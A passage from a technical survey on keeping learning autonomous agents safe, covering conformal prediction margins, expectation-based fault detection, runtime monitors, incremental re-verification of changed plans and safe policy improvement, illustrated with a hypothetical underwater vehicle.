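In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured what happens when designers ignore these reactions. They used conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors so that the margin should hold at a chosen rate. In one set of simulations, three vehicles that all used such margins crossed paths. The target was for the vehicles' actual positions to fall outside the predicted regions at most 10 per cent of the time.

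| How the vehicles set their margins | Positions outside the region | Collisions | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Once, from early data | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeatedly, from new data | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeatedly, with a retrained predictor | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

When the margin was set only once, it missed the target by a factor of four, because the vehicles behaved differently after they all began to leave room for error. In a two-vehicle test where only one vehicle used a margin, the same method was far too cautious. Positions fell outside the region only 0.3 per cent of the time, although 15 per cent was allowed, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Designers who ignore how vehicles react to the margin therefore can't assume that any error will be on the safe side.

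Binny and Dixit prove that repeated updates settle if each change in the margin causes a smaller one at the next update (k below 1 in the patrol boat example). Real systems may not meet this condition. When Binny and Dixit ran the three-vehicle test for more than four rounds without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again.

Their guarantee applies once the margins have settled, so it leaves the earlier rounds uncovered. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. Their agent runs its current plan many times and measures a margin q that covers the peer's behavior. Before switching to a new plan, it enlarges the margin:

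new margin ≥ q + b × (change in the plan)

The number b limits how far the peer's path can shift for a given change in the agent's plan. A small change needs little extra margin, so the agent can start with a large margin and reduce it step by step. After each round of data, the agent has a high-confidence guarantee that its next plan is safe with at least the chosen probability.

They tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90 per cent. The enlarged margin met the target in every round. Without the extra term, the pedestrian's path almost never stayed within the predicted region in the early rounds, although the method later recovered. Margins based on the first round's data, or on data from a pedestrian who didn't react, also failed almost completely.

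A second test used six simulated quadcopters, one of which planned with the new method. That quadcopter reduced its margin from 8 metres to about 1 metre without a collision. But the simpler methods also avoided every collision, because the other five quadcopters had learned in training to keep clear. The test shows that the method can be efficient, but it provides little evidence about safety among less cooperative agents.

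*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) pursues a similar aim with a filter on the robot's actions. The method makes the robot more or less cautious depending on how uncertain the person's behavior is, and offers guarantees that hold with high probability.

The underwater vehicle would struggle to meet the assumptions of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. It would need a margin that is safe from the start and a valid limit on how strongly a vessel can react. It would also need many encounters under each plan, but it can't repeat a meeting with a patrol boat 1,000 times. Most importantly, the way the vessel reacts must not change between rounds. A hostile crew could react mildly while the vehicle was reducing its margin, then close in once the margin was small.

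## Noticing during operation that a model is wrong

A goal-driven autonomy agent reconsiders its goal only after it detects a discrepancy, so it can notice an error in its model only if one of its expectations turns out to be false. An agent that checks too few facts misses faults, while one that checks too many spends energy on sensing and reconsiders its goals unnecessarily.

### Five kinds of expectation

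Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, classify expectations by which facts the agent compares with its observations. One of their examples is an agent that switches on beacons while an opponent switches them off again. In an invented version, a robot starts beside beacon A, and its goal is for beacons A and B both to be on. Its plan has five actions:

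1. switch on beacon A
2. unlock the gate
3. open the gate
4. drive through the gate to beacon B
5. switch on beacon B.

The robot can switch on a beacon only if it is beside the beacon and the beacon has power. Suppose it has just completed the fourth action. What it checks now depends on the kind of expectation:

- Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. The robot checks that it is beside B and that B has power.
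- State expectations cover everything the model predicts, including facts that have nothing to do with the plan. If the model contains 20 facts, the robot checks all 20.
- Informed expectations cover the accumulated effects of every action so far, except those that a later action reversed. The robot checks that A is on, that the gate is unlocked and open, and that it is beside B.
- Goal regression expectations cover only what the rest of the plan needs in order to reach the goal. The robot checks that A is on, that it is beside B and that B has power.
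- Goldilocks expectations cover what the rest of the plan needs in order to end with all its accumulated effects in place. The robot checks everything on the informed list, and also that B has power.

Goal regression works backwards from the goal. For each action aᵢ, the agent calculates:

regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ)

Here regᵢ is the set of facts that must hold after the action, add(aᵢ) is the set of facts that the action makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is its set of preconditions. In the example, the agent starts with "A on, B on". It removes "B on", because the last action will achieve that, and adds the last action's preconditions. Goldilocks expectations use the same rule but start from the effects that should remain at the end of the plan, so an agent can use them when it has a plan but no explicit goal.

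The table shows how each kind responds to four changes that might happen during the drive. Only the first two threaten the goal.

| Change during the drive | Immediate | State | Informed | Goal regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent switches off A | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| B loses power | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The gate blows shut behind the robot | No alarm | Needless alarm | Needless alarm | No alarm | Needless alarm |
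| Mud covers a road the robot won't use | No alarm | Needless alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Facts to check | 2 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With informed expectations, the robot would discover the power failure only when B failed to light. Goal regression does best here, but it depends on the current plan. If the opponent switches off A, the robot has to drive back, so the shut gate matters. An alarm that is needless under one plan can be useful under another, which especially matters for an agent that changes its goals. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, prefer informed expectations because these remain useful however the agent decides to complete its task.

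### What the comparisons found

Dannenhauer and colleagues measured the cost of sensing in two simulated domains. In Marsworld, the agent had to make a signal by activating enough beacons, fires or flares, any of which could go out. In Blockscraft, it built a ten-block tower while unseen agents added and removed blocks. Seeing nearby objects added nothing to the sensing cost, but each check on something out of view added one unit.

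Across 1,000 random scenarios in each domain, agents with immediate expectations failed to achieve most of their goals because they stopped when they wrongly believed they had finished. Agents with informed expectations achieved all their goals. Agents that kept checking everything they had ever seen also achieved all their goals, but they needed significantly more sensing.

In a second experiment, the agents confirmed their goals before stopping, so all of them eventually succeeded. The researchers varied how often the agents checked their informed expectations. The table gives average sensing as a share of the maximum possible.

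| When the agent checked | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Every 2 actions | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Every 10 actions | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Only when the goal seemed complete | 15.1% | 13.3% |

Checking every five actions took the least effort overall. Agents that checked less often were more likely to believe wrongly that they had finished, which led to more work and more sensing. For these agents, a late discovery meant only extra effort, but an underwater vehicle that is slow to notice a hostile vessel may be unable to recover.

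Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila's *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents* extends the scheme to quantities such as fuel, which it represents as ranges. In its example, a rover starts with 10 units of fuel and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 units per move. After three moves, informed expectations predict that 6.7 to 7.3 units remain. If the plan has only one move left, goal regression requires 1.1 units. A reading of 5 would satisfy goal regression, because the rover can still finish. It would violate the informed expectation, however, which shows that the rover is using more fuel than expected. For quantities, Goldilocks expectations check both ranges.

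They ran 200 trials in each of two domains. In their version of Marsworld, where the rover could suffer damage that raised its fuel use, agents with informed expectations failed in 27 per cent of trials and the other agents never failed. In their version of Blockscraft, agents failed in about 70 per cent of trials with immediate expectations, 29 per cent with informed ones, and none with goal regression or Goldilocks expectations. Agents with goal regression used more fuel in Marsworld, because they ignored the damage until the rest of the plan was at risk. Agents with informed expectations did worse than in the tests by Dannenhauer and colleagues, whose agents also checked the preconditions of each action before taking it.

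Regression is much weaker when the agent doesn't know its goal. In *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila had agents build a tower while an arsonist set blocks on fire. Each attempt to stack a block had an even chance of knocking the tower over. The agents followed a plan that did not state the goal explicitly, so regression covered only the preconditions of the remaining actions. Agents with regression expectations failed nearly every time, as did those with immediate expectations, while agents with Goldilocks expectations never failed.

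A discrepancy alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong or something unusual has happened. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues therefore describe a sixth kind of expectation, metacognitive expectations, which apply to the agent's own reasoning. For example, the agent may expect to find an explanation for every discrepancy. If a mechanical fault makes a car stop much sooner than predicted, the car detects a discrepancy it can't explain, which prompts it to examine its model. A human expert still has to write these expectations, and they don't help if the agent finds a wrong explanation, as when the vehicle mistakes a fishing net for a current.

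### How learning can hide a fault

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the action model and the agent did not change it. An agent that learns its model adjusts it until the expectations calculated from it match the observations. The discrepancy then disappears, whether it arose because the original model was wrong or because the vehicle broke.

Suppose damage raises the rover's fuel use to 1.5 units per move. After the first move, the rover expects to have 8.9 to 9.1 units left but has only 8.5, so it detects a discrepancy. If it then learns that a move uses 1.4 to 1.6 units, it expects to have 6.9 to 7.1 units after the next move. It has 7.0, so it detects no discrepancy. The planner needs the new range to avoid running out of fuel, but the rover no longer has any sign that it is damaged. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the new range is accurate,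 unlike the other vehicle's learned expectation of pings after dark.

Slow faults may never raise an alarm. In another invented example, a worn bearing raises the underwater vehicle's energy use by 1 per cent a day. Each day, the vehicle expects to use as much energy as the day before, give or take 10 per cent. It detects no discrepancy, although it uses 35 per cent more energy after 30 days than at launch, and 82 per cent more after 60. If it compared each day's use with the launch figure, with the same tolerance, it would raise an alarm on day 10.

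A fixed reference also triggers alarms about harmless changes, such as moving to waters with stronger currents. The vehicle can use the learned figure for planning and keep the launch figure for detecting faults, but someone has to decide when the higher figure is acceptable. If the agent makes that decision itself, it can hide the fault again.

### Monitors with fixed assumptions

A runtime monitor watches a running system and reports when a property or an assumption fails. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) build one from the same assumptions they use in model checking. They write the assumptions as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that can occur, and use it to generate both the monitor and the environment for the model checker.

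*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) explains that after each event, the monitor looks for a rule that permits the event at that point. If it finds one, it moves to a new expression that describes what may happen next. If it finds none, it reports an error.

The researchers tested this on an adaptive cruise control. When they allowed every combination of its four perceptions, the model checker covered 949 states in 20 minutes. They then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This cut the search to 355 states and less than five minutes.

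They also changed the program to let the driver override it. A driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could now prevent the car from ever braking, so the safety property was false in general, though it still held under the assumption that drivers don't do this. In a motorway simulation, breaking the assumption could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the violation when the unsafe acceleration took place.

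During testing, designers can use these reports to correct their assumptions and then repeat the model checking. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a deployed system hand control to a person or a failsafe, or reason about whether it is still safe.

Learning can't change what counts as a violation as long as the agent can't alter the monitor. The underwater vehicle's monitor could store the energy-use figure set at launch and the limit on the current assumed in the proof of its return time. It could also store the rule that the agent must come to believe a hostile vessel is near when it detects both pings and engine noise. That rule would have exposed the error about night-time pings, but only if it included a deadline. Without one, the monitor could never report a violation, because the agent might still form the belief later.

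A monitor covers only the assumptions that someone wrote down, and it may miss the same errors as the agent. In Ferrando and colleagues' system, the monitor watches the facts that the sensor software passes to the agent. If that software mislabels a ping as engine noise, the monitor receives the same label.

Another kind of monitor is meant to warn of a failure before it happens. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) predict whether a system will violate a requirement within a set time, so that it can switch to a failsafe first. Model checking can make this prediction but is usually too slow to run during operation, so they train a neural network to approximate the model checker's results. They use conformal prediction, the method behind Binny and Dixit's safety margins, to reject the network's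 least reliable predictions. Because the model checker relies on a model of the system, the network can reproduce that model's errors.

### Turning past errors into a margin

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains how conformal prediction calculates a margin, then adapts the method to changing conditions.

Suppose the underwater vehicle has predicted the speed of the current 19 times and recorded the size of each error. For a margin with 90 per cent coverage, it uses the 18th smallest error. The method assumes that the errors, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90 per cent, chance of falling within the margin.

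This works for any predictor, because a poor one simply gets a wider margin. But the errors stop being exchangeable when the tide turns or the vehicle moves to different waters. Gibbs and Candès respond by adjusting the margin after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and αₜ is the rate the method uses to choose its margin at time t. The value of errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin (a miss) and 0 if it did not (a hit). The step size γ controls how quickly the method adapts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next margin. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

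Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. A version that kept αₜ fixed clearly failed on four of them, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed close to 90 per cent on all 12.

They also prove a bound on the average miss rate after T predictions:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

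With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound holds without any assumption about the data, even if an opponent chooses every outcome, because αₜ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If αₜ drops below 0, the margin includes every possible value, so the method can't miss and αₜ rises again, while above 1 the margin includes nothing, so the method always misses and αₜ falls.

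The method can also hide faults. If a failing sensor makes the vehicle's predictions worse, the margin widens until the miss rate returns to its normal 10 per cent, so designers have to monitor the width of the margin to detect the fault.

### Why a good average does not protect a single moment

The bound of 181/T is loose for short missions. If the vehicle makes one prediction an hour, the bound guarantees an average miss rate of at most 20 per cent only after 1,810 hours, or about 75 days.

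Coverage can match its target on average and still fail during dangerous periods. If the vehicle makes 1,000 predictions and misses 100, its coverage is 90 per cent, but all 100 misses could come while a hostile vessel is nearby. The adaptive method limits such runs but does not prevent them. Suppose the current changes so much that every new error is larger than any the vehicle has on record, and the vehicle does not update its records. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, it can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below 0. With hourly predictions, its margin would be too narrow for almost a day, and then too wide to plan with.

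Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, show that a method can meet the long-run coverage target without using the data. A method that includes every possible value in nine predictions out of ten, and no values in the tenth, has an average coverage of exactly 90 per cent, but none of its margins is useful. They propose adding up how far the chance of coverage is from the target at each moment, so that periods of too much and too little coverage can't cancel out.

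Forcing the average to stay very close to the target can make individual predictions worse. A perfect forecaster with a 10 per cent chance of missing each time would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, but chance alone would typically shift that count by about 30. If a rule allows less variation than this, the method has to change good margins just to correct the count. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods whose average must stay within a constant multiple of T^(−β) of the target, where a larger β is stricter. They prove that such a method can still match ordinary conformal prediction, in rate, on stable data when β is at most 1/2, but not when it is larger. The adaptive method with a constant step corresponds to β = 1, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even if conditions never change.

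The method also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. If the vehicle predicts the current 24 hours ahead, it has to wait a day for that feedback. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to delayed feedback by splitting the updates into separate sequences. With 24 sequences, each receives only one update a day and the bound becomes 24 times looser, so the 75 days in the earlier calculation become about five years.

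Liang and colleagues offer a method better suited to fault detection, which keeps its margin fixed for a period and counts the misses. With a 10 per cent target, 100 predictions should produce about 10 misses, give or take 3, so 25 misses would suggest that conditions have changed. When the count suggests a change, the method raises an alarm and starts a new calibration. It checks many stretches of recent data, because otherwise a period with too many misses could cancel out one with too few. They prove that the method's total error is close to the best possible when the data points are independent. However, the proof uses such a high alarm threshold that, after 10,000 predictions, it would take more than 7,500 consecutive misses to trigger the alarm, unless a scheduled recalculation of the margin came first. A vehicle would need a much lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

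### When the alarm comes too late or gives no direction

An alarm helps only if the agent has time to respond. Suppose a hostile vessel is 3,000 metres from an underwater vehicle's safe point and heads there at 8 metres per second, so it will arrive in 375 seconds. The vehicle is 600 metres from the safe point and needs 300 seconds to get there at top speed. That leaves 75 seconds to detect the vessel, explain the sounds, change the goal and plan a route. If the vehicle checks for vessels every two minutes, it may raise the alarm too late to reach the safe point before the vessel does.

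Even when an agent detects a discrepancy quickly, it may not know which response is safe. A fishing net and a strong current can produce the same discrepancy. The vehicle should stop its propeller if it is caught in a net, but stopping in a current would let it drift away.

The response may also depend on the model that has just failed. If the vehicle retreats because its predictions of the current are wrong, its planner still uses those predictions to choose the route and estimate the energy needed. When the vehicle is out of contact, it needs a fallback that designers have already checked without relying on the learned model. An alarm can trigger that fallback, for instance through a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

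## Checking the agent again after it learns

When an agent corrects a faulty model, any proof that relied on the old model no longer applies to the agent. The obvious remedy is to verify the agent again. An agent at sea has to run the verification on board, without an engineer, and fast enough to use the result.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) describes a cycle of verification and repair. Designers verify the agent's plan and repair any faults before launch. After launch, the agent verifies its plan again each time learning changes it. If the check fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan. Gordon concentrates on making these repeated checks fast and leaves repair to later research.

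In the main example, a lander and two rovers explore a planet. The far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. Each machine's plan is a finite automaton, and it moves between states depending on what it and the others have just done. A model checker combined the three plans into a joint plan and confirmed two properties:

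□¬(I_deliver ∧ L_transmit)

□(F_deliver ⇒ ◇L_receive)

The top line shows an invariance property, which forbids an action or a combination of actions. Here, the intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. The bottom line shows a response property, which requires one action to eventually follow another. Here, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must later receive.

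### Which changes need no new check

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Every sequence of actions the new plan allows was also possible under the old plan. Both properties held for all the old sequences, so they still hold for those that remain, and the lander doesn't need to be checked again. The same argument applies when an agent narrows the conditions for moving between two states.

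This holds for response properties too, because deleting a step between the delivery and the receipt removes the whole sequence, including the delivery. The danger is that the agent deletes so much that no sequence is left. An empty plan satisfies every property, so Gordon notes that the learner has to check for this separately.

Adding a transition, or widening the conditions for an existing one, can create sequences that nobody has checked. Other changes move a condition from one transition to another. If the receiving transition already exists, or leads back to the same state, no new action becomes possible and invariance properties still hold. But response properties can fail, because the agent may now repeat a loop forever without reaching the response.

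| Change to the plan | Invariance, one joint plan | Response, one joint plan | Either, if each agent keeps its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | No check | No check | No check |
| Move a condition to an existing transition | No check | Check | Check |
| Stay in a state instead of leaving it | No check | Check | Check |
| Move a condition to a new transition | Check | Check | Check |
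| Add or widen a transition | Check | Check | Check |

The right-hand column is stricter because a change that is harmless in one agent's plan alone can be harmful in combination with the other agents' plans. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it stays in its transmitting state when it would have switched to receiving. Meanwhile, the intermediary rover has collected samples and moved to its delivering state. The rover can now deliver while the lander is transmitting, which breaks the invariance property.

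The underwater vehicle's rule about retreating from a hostile vessel is a response property. If the vehicle learned to ignore that rule and continue its survey, the change would count in Gordon's scheme as staying in a state instead of leaving it, rather than as a deletion, because the vehicle still does something when a hostile vessel appears. That change needs a new check, which the vehicle would fail.

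### How a partial check saves time

A full check builds the joint plan and searches it from the beginning. When one transition changes, Gordon's general incremental method updates only the affected joint states, then restarts the search from those that the original search had reached.

Gordon tested this on three randomly generated agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states. The tests ran on a Sun Ultra 10, a workstation from the late 1990s. After a random change to one agent's plan, the incremental method cut the average time to check invariance properties from 0.40 seconds to under 0.002 seconds, and the time to check response properties from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds.

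The largest speedup came from a test for response properties, used when an agent widens an existing transition in a single joint plan to allow another action. The test checks that the new action doesn't itself require a response. If the transition previously guaranteed a response, the test also checks that the new action provides one. Neither check involves a search, and the test took about 0.000006 seconds, compared with 2,870 seconds for a full check, making it almost half a billion times faster.

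The full check searched for every violation and found an average of 12,553, while the special test only determines whether to accept the change. On the same problems, the general incremental method still took 2,424 seconds, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Half of the special test's predictions were wrong, but every error was a false alarm about a safe change, so the test did not approve any unsafe ones.

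Gordon argues that false alarms matter little because the agent can test many alternative changes in the time one full check takes. This holds if one of the alternatives is as useful as the rejected change, but an agent that urgently needs one particular change may have to run the full check anyway.

The method doesn't cover probabilities or deadlines. The automata also describe which actions the agents take, but not whether those actions still work. A rover's plan can pass every check even if its wheels no longer take it to the planned location.

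### Learning what an action now does

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) describes a belief-desire-intention agent with a self-model that lists the preconditions and expected effects of each action. If an action keeps failing, the agent marks it first as suspect and then as deprecated. The agent can then learn a new description of the action, and a planner patches the plans that use it. Agent Java PathFinder, the model checker that Dennis and colleagues used, verifies each patched plan before the agent relies on it.

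Stringer (2025) built much of this proposal in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester. The agent logs what each action achieved. When an action has failed a set number of times, the agent replaces its expected effects with those in the log, favouring frequent and recent outcomes. In one example, a rover tries to drive from waypoint B to waypoint D but ends up at C. The agent updates the action's description, then patches the plan by adding a move from C to D.

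Stringer tested the agent in three simulated settings, with 50 runs at each failure rate. When an action failed, the agent moved to the wrong place or did not move. The table gives the share of missions the agent completed.

| Actions that fail | Four waypoints | Nine waypoints | Hallway and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 100% | 82% | 32% |
| All | 99% | 58% | 8% |

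The agent did worst in the hallway, where it had few alternative routes. In the bottom row, it completed an average of 55 per cent of missions, which the thesis's abstract wrongly calls a "55% average increase". Patching was also faster than rebuilding every plan. With nine waypoints, finding one patch took the planner about a fortieth of the time.

These results show that the agent can keep working, but they do not show that it stays safe. Stringer did not evaluate verification of the changed programs, and reports that the objective of preserving safety properties during learning was "not entirely satisfied". Agent Java PathFinder is usually too slow for an agent that needs a patch quickly. Stringer suggests verifying patches while the agent is idle, or verifying a set of likely repairs in advance.

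The missing check matters because a patch can produce the right result and still have a harmful side effect. In a hypothetical case, the underwater vehicle can no longer reach its next survey area below the surface, so the planner patches in a route along the surface. The vehicle reaches the area, but a hostile vessel may have seen it. Stringer describes a related fault in which a patch's side effect makes the next action in the plan impossible.

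The learned descriptions also depend on accurate sensors. Stringer and colleagues assume that every report the agent receives is correct. Stringer says that if a sensor fails, the agent simply learns that its action no longer achieves anything.

Learning can itself be dangerous. Stringer gives the example of a drone whose faulty rotor makes it lose an extra ten metres of height whenever it moves. If the drone keeps experimenting to learn the new effects of moving, it could hit the ground. In such cases, both works recommend a controlled stop.

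### Several models, each with its own proof

Designers can do more of the work before launch if they can foresee how their model might be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent several candidate models of the environment, each with its own control program and proof. The statement to prove has this form:

init ⇒ [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

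Here init describes the starting conditions and ctrl is the control program. The differential equations in plant describe how the physical system moves. The star means that control and movement alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. The whole formula means that if the system starts as init describes, it always stays safe.

Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates through verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and return a changed model with its own proof. For example, an update might add a current to the equations for the underwater vehicle. It would then have to tighten the control program's limits to keep the vehicle safe, and adjust the proof to match. The updates need a lot of computation, so they are easiest to apply at design time.

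Each candidate also comes with two monitors. One checks whether the candidate's control program permits an action, and the other checks whether the observed result fits the candidate's equations. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. take an action that every remaining model permits
2. observe the result
3. discard any model that the result contradicts.

If one of the candidates is accurate, no observation contradicts it, so it stays in the set. The agent then takes only actions that the accurate model permits, and that model's proof covers them. The agent doesn't have to know which model is accurate. This improves on an earlier method by Fulton, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, where the proof applied only while observations fitted a single model. When observations stopped fitting that model, the agent tried to get back to conditions that it covered.

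In a hypothetical example, the underwater vehicle must always be able to return to its safe point within 20 minutes. The designers supply three models, each with a steady current flowing against the returning vehicle at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second.

| Models that remain (metres per second) | Greatest permitted distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 | 600 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 |

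The vehicle at first stays within 600 metres. If it measures a current of 1.0 metres per second, it discards the other two models and can go out to 1,200 metres. One version of the algorithm favours actions that rule out models, so the vehicle might measure the current early in its mission.

This only works if the models make specific predictions. A model that allows any current up to 1.5 metres per second is consistent with weeks of calm water, so the vehicle would never discard it and would always have to stay within 600 metres.

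The set can also run out of models, as when the current rises to 1.8 metres per second and the vehicle discards all three. The rule that every remaining model must permit an action then excludes nothing, so the vehicle needs a separate fallback. Fulton and Platzer also require that at least one action be acceptable to all the remaining models. A fishing net and a strong current could violate this condition because they require opposite responses.

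Keeping several models would have helped the vehicle that learned to expect pings after dark. Its surveys also fitted a longer rule, that pings begin after dark only when there is no engine noise. If the vehicle had kept both rules and acted in a way that was safe under both, it would have retreated on the sixth survey.

### Putting new estimates into an old formula

When the agent learns a new probability rather than a new kind of event, it can use a formula that designers prepared before launch instead of running a model checker at sea. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that uses this method while it helps a person get dressed. The designers model the task as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. They derive formulas for outcomes such as reaching a particular state, leaving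 the probabilities as variables that the robot later fills in with its latest estimates.

In an invented example, the underwater vehicle makes up to three attempts to send a report, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that the report gets through is:

1 − (1 − p)³

The dressing robot updates each estimate by combining the designers' original value with its own observations:

new estimate = (c₀ × original value + k × weighted average) / (c₀ + k)

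Here k is the number of observations, and c₀ controls how much the original value counts. The average gives more weight to recent observations, so the robot can respond to changes in the person's behaviour.

Suppose the underwater vehicle used this rule with an original value of 0.9 and c₀ = 10. If 30 attempts have a weighted average of 0.7, the new estimate is 0.75. The chance that a report gets through falls from 99.9 to 98.4 per cent. The vehicle would immediately detect that it no longer met a 99 per cent requirement.

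*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) also combines prior estimates with data from operation, and learns the probabilities for each state separately. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) verify Markov chains whose probabilities come from machine-learning models, including neural networks. They turn verification into an optimisation problem and solve it up to 100 times faster than existing solvers.

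However, a fast check can still rely on inaccurate estimates. A formula gives a precise answer for p = 0.75 even if that estimate is based on only four attempts by the agent.

### Checking every model that fits the data

A more cautious agent replaces each estimate with a range and requires the property to hold for every value in it. Hoeffding's inequality tells the agent how wide the range must be. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of successes in n independent observations. Then:

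P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence that the error is less than ε, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives:

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

If the agent needs 1,000 estimates to be right at the same time, it can divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. Each estimate then gets 0.005 per cent, and 0.00005 replaces 0.05 in the formula.

| Permitted error | Observations for one estimate | Observations for each of 1,000 estimates |
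|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 530 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,120 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 52,984 |

Suppose reports must get through at least 95 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the vehicle's attempts have succeeded. After 47 attempts, the range for p runs from 0.55 to 0.95. At the lower end, a report gets through only 90.9 per cent of the time, so the vehicle can't confirm that it meets the requirement. After 185 attempts with the same success rate, the lower end is 0.65. At that value, a report gets through 95.7 per cent of the time, which is enough to meet the requirement.

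Larger models need far more data. To estimate 1,000 probabilities within 0.01, the vehicle would need about 53 million observations. At one a minute, this would take about a century, even if the vehicle divided its time evenly among the situations. In practice, it would have the least data about rare situations, which may be the most dangerous.

Even an error of 0.01 can be too large. If the vehicle estimates a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each hour safely, its estimated chance of getting through 100 hours is about 90 per cent. With an error of 0.01, the true hourly chance could be as low as 98.9 per cent, which would reduce the chance over 100 hours to about 33 per cent.

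Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true probability is, so it can require more data than necessary. For rare failures, designers can use tighter bounds that need less data. For example, 299 trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. However, these bounds don't help with situations that the agent has never entered.

### Accepting only changes that help in every plausible model

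Safe policy improvement uses the same set of models to decide whether the agent should change its policy, or rule for choosing actions. Let 𝓜 be the set of plausible models, and let V_M(π) be the average score of policy π in model M. The agent adopts the new policy only if:

V_M(π_new) ≥ V_M(π_current) for every M in 𝓜

The table gives invented scores for three policies, measured as the number of surveys that the vehicle completes out of 100.

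| Plausible model | Usual route | Shortcut | Usual route at slack tide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak current | 80 | 95 | 84 |
| Moderate current | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| Strong current | 70 | 40 | 71 |

An agent that trusted the most likely model might take the shortcut if that model had a weak or moderate current. An agent using safe policy improvement rejects the shortcut because that route does much worse in a strong current. It can leave at slack tide, when the current is weakest, because that is better in all three models.

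The guarantee is relative to the current policy, so if that policy is dangerous, the new one may be too. A single score can also improve even as risk increases. If the score rewards fast surveys, for example, the time saved could outweigh a higher chance of losing the vehicle. Designers can avoid this by also requiring that the risk not increase in any plausible model.

According to Delgrange, recent theorems extend safe policy improvement to deep neural networks, but researchers don't yet have practical algorithms that use the learned model directly to choose actions.

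Delgrange proposes recalibrating the guarantee whenever the model changes. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and it appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. After each update, the agent would recalculate how well it meets its specification and how uncertain that result is. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject the update, request more data or direct the agent to explore an important gap in its model.

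In the reporting example, the vehicle exceeds its 95 per cent requirement by 0.7 percentage points after 185 attempts. If the success rate in a new set of 185 attempts is 70 per cent, the lower end of the range drops to 0.60 and the guarantee falls to 93.6 per cent. The vehicle could then allow a fourth attempt, which would raise the guarantee to 97.4 per cent.

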